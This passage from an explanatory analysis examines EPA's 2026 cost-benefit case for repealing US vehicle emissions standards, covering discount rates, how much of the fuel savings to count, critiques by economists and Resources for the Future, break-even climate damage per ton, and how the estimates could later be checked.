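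A higher discount rate strengthens the case for repeal in the first row because buyers save on the vehicle immediately but pay for the extra fuel over many years.

#### How much of the fuel cost to count

The largest disagreement is over fuel. Stricter standards lead to vehicles that use less fuel, so repeal raises fuel bills. In 2024 EPA counted those bills over a vehicle's whole life, but in two of the 2026 scenarios it counts only the first 2.5 years, which improves the result for repeal by $970 billion at the government's forecast prices.

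EPA starts from evidence that many buyers will not pay a dollar more for a car that saves them a dollar of fuel. They may be inattentive or poorly informed, in which case the later savings are a real benefit of the standards. Or they may know that an efficient car is worse in some other way, such as acceleration, and that loss may cancel out the later savings. EPA thinks both explanations are probably partly true and calls its scenarios a "bounding exercise." By its account, the cost of repeal likely lies between the estimate that counts 2.5 years of fuel savings and the higher one that counts all of them.

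The studies EPA reviewed are inconclusive. One found that buyers of new vehicles take 75% to 129% of future fuel costs into account, while another found 39%. EPA accepts that its 2.5-year assumption is at the low end. The assumption is hardest to defend for heavy trucks, whose owners run them as a business and watch fuel costs closely. In its model, EPA assumes that these owners will consider technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, yet it counts only 2.5 years of their fuel costs.

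At the government's forecast prices and a 3% discount rate, repeal breaks even if about 81% of the later fuel costs are a real loss to buyers. This calculation leaves out any harm from pollution.

#### What the critics changed

A dozen economists challenged EPA's analysis in *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, published in the journal *Science*. In the abstract, they attribute the contradictory official verdicts of recent years to "selective assumptions" instead of new evidence. An Associated Press story carried by AgriNews, *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026), reports that their corrections to EPA's treatment of fuel savings, technology prices and mileage lower the benefit of repeal by about $1.5 trillion, leaving a net loss of $670 billion. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping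 Vehicle Emissions Standards* (December 2026) gives the same figure for the analysis by Arthur van Benthem, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania.

If the correction starts from EPA's gain of $790 billion, counting all the fuel, as EPA did in its first scenario, could account for nearly $1 trillion of it. The other changes would have to account for the remaining $490 billion or so. One outside scholar told the Associated Press that any one of the errors was enough to turn the gain into a loss. That is true of the fuel error at the government's forecast prices and a 3% discount rate, but not at 7% or with cheap oil.

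In August 2026, Resources for the Future used its own model of the car market to estimate a loss of at least $700 billion through 2050 (more than $800 billion on the project's summary page). The estimate covers only cars and other light vehicles, but it includes climate damage, which EPA left out. The model estimates how much better or worse off buyers are, instead of counting fuel over a chosen number of years. Resources for the Future also assumes that manufacturers will not make their cars less efficient than in 2025, whereas EPA assumes they will remove any technology that does not pay for itself within 2.5 years.

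The two critiques therefore measure different things, and their similar totals are partly a coincidence. They also may not be fully independent, since Resources for the Future lists the *Science* article among its own publications.

EPA told the Associated Press that it stood by its analysis and had updated its assumptions about fuel prices and demand for electric vehicles. Some of those updates are uncontroversial. For example, Resources for the Future also updated its analysis to reflect that Congress had ended the tax credits for electric vehicles. But its researchers point out that EPA's fuel prices do not account for the Iran war. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that EPA modeled stable or falling oil prices, and suggests that Congress could ask for scenarios with rising prices.

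#### Climate damage as a break-even figure

EPA expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases by 2055 but puts no dollar value on the damage. The agency argues that the effect on global temperature is too small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. Resources for the Future answers that many small changes add up, and that analysts should report the uncertainty instead of leaving the effect out.

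A break-even calculation can be done without settling that argument. Dividing EPA's net savings by the extra tons gives the average damage per ton, in present value, that would cancel the savings. At a 3% discount rate, that is about $30 with cheap oil and all fuel costs counted, $95 with the government's fuel prices and 2.5 years of fuel, and $111 with cheap oil and 2.5 years of fuel. With the government's fuel prices and all fuel costs counted, repeal loses money even before climate damage is included.

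In 2023 EPA estimated the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. The first Trump administration had used less than $10, counting only damage within the United States. With the higher figure, repeal very probably fails the cost-benefit test in all four scenarios. With the lower one, it passes in three. The main question is therefore whether Americans should count harm to people in other countries, and readers can see that without trusting anyone's total.

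Health effects add to this. EPA did not put a dollar value on them, in line with its new practice for fine particles and ozone. Resources for the Future estimates the harm from dirtier air at about $780 billion, but that figure also covers the repeal of power plant limits.

#### How an overestimated cost becomes an overestimated saving

What EPA counts as savings from repeal is the compliance cost that manufacturers and drivers avoid:

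Savings from repeal = cost of vehicles and chargers with the standards − cost without them

If the estimated cost of complying with a rule is too high by a quarter, so is the estimated saving from repealing it. An agency adopting the rule has some reason to correct the overestimate, because it makes the rule look worse. In a repeal, the same error supports the agency's decision, so the agency doesn't have that reason to correct it, and companies that welcome the repeal have no reason to object.

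Some evidence suggests that EPA's figure is too high. Its model assumes that manufacturers must keep performance constant while they cut emissions, although EPA cites unpublished research suggesting that making vehicles smaller is much cheaper. It may also double-count part of the same loss to include the cost of keeping performance constant and then discard most of the fuel savings because performance might suffer.

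For heavy trucks, EPA modeled only one way to comply. It assumed that buyers would keep choosing electric or hydrogen trucks even where the extra cost would take more than 15 years to recover. EPA says manufacturers might more plausibly turn to hybrids or restrict sales of their dirtiest models, but it did not estimate the cost of either option. Hybrids would reduce the cost of complying, while limits on sales could harm buyers in ways that are hard to value in dollars.

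Still, if the savings were 25% smaller, the result would not reverse in the scenarios that count only 2.5 years of fuel. The number of years of fuel counted matters more than an error of that size in technology costs.

#### What someone would need to check these figures

All these figures are forecasts, including the losses critics estimate. Nobody has observed what the repeal saved or cost, even where two models agree. The Congressional Research Service also reports that EPA forecast net benefits from adopting the latest standards in 2024 of about $2 trillion for lighter vehicles and $280 billion for heavy ones. The projected changes in emissions in the 2024 and 2026 analyses are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, but the analyses value different effects and cannot simply be compared.

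EPA's estimates for the repeal will be harder to check later than those for an ordinary rule, where researchers can observe what firms spend to comply. After a repeal, researchers can observe vehicle prices and fuel use without the standards, but they can't observe the $1.1 trillion in vehicle costs that EPA says buyers avoided. To check that figure, they would need manufacturers' product plans and parts costs from before the repeal, which companies are unlikely to publish unless someone asks for them soon. EPA has at least put its models in the public record.

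The repeal also ended manufacturers' duty to measure and report greenhouse gas emissions. Fuel-economy tests under other laws can supply some of the missing data for cars. Countries that keep similar limits may serve as a comparison, since many of the same companies sell vehicles there.
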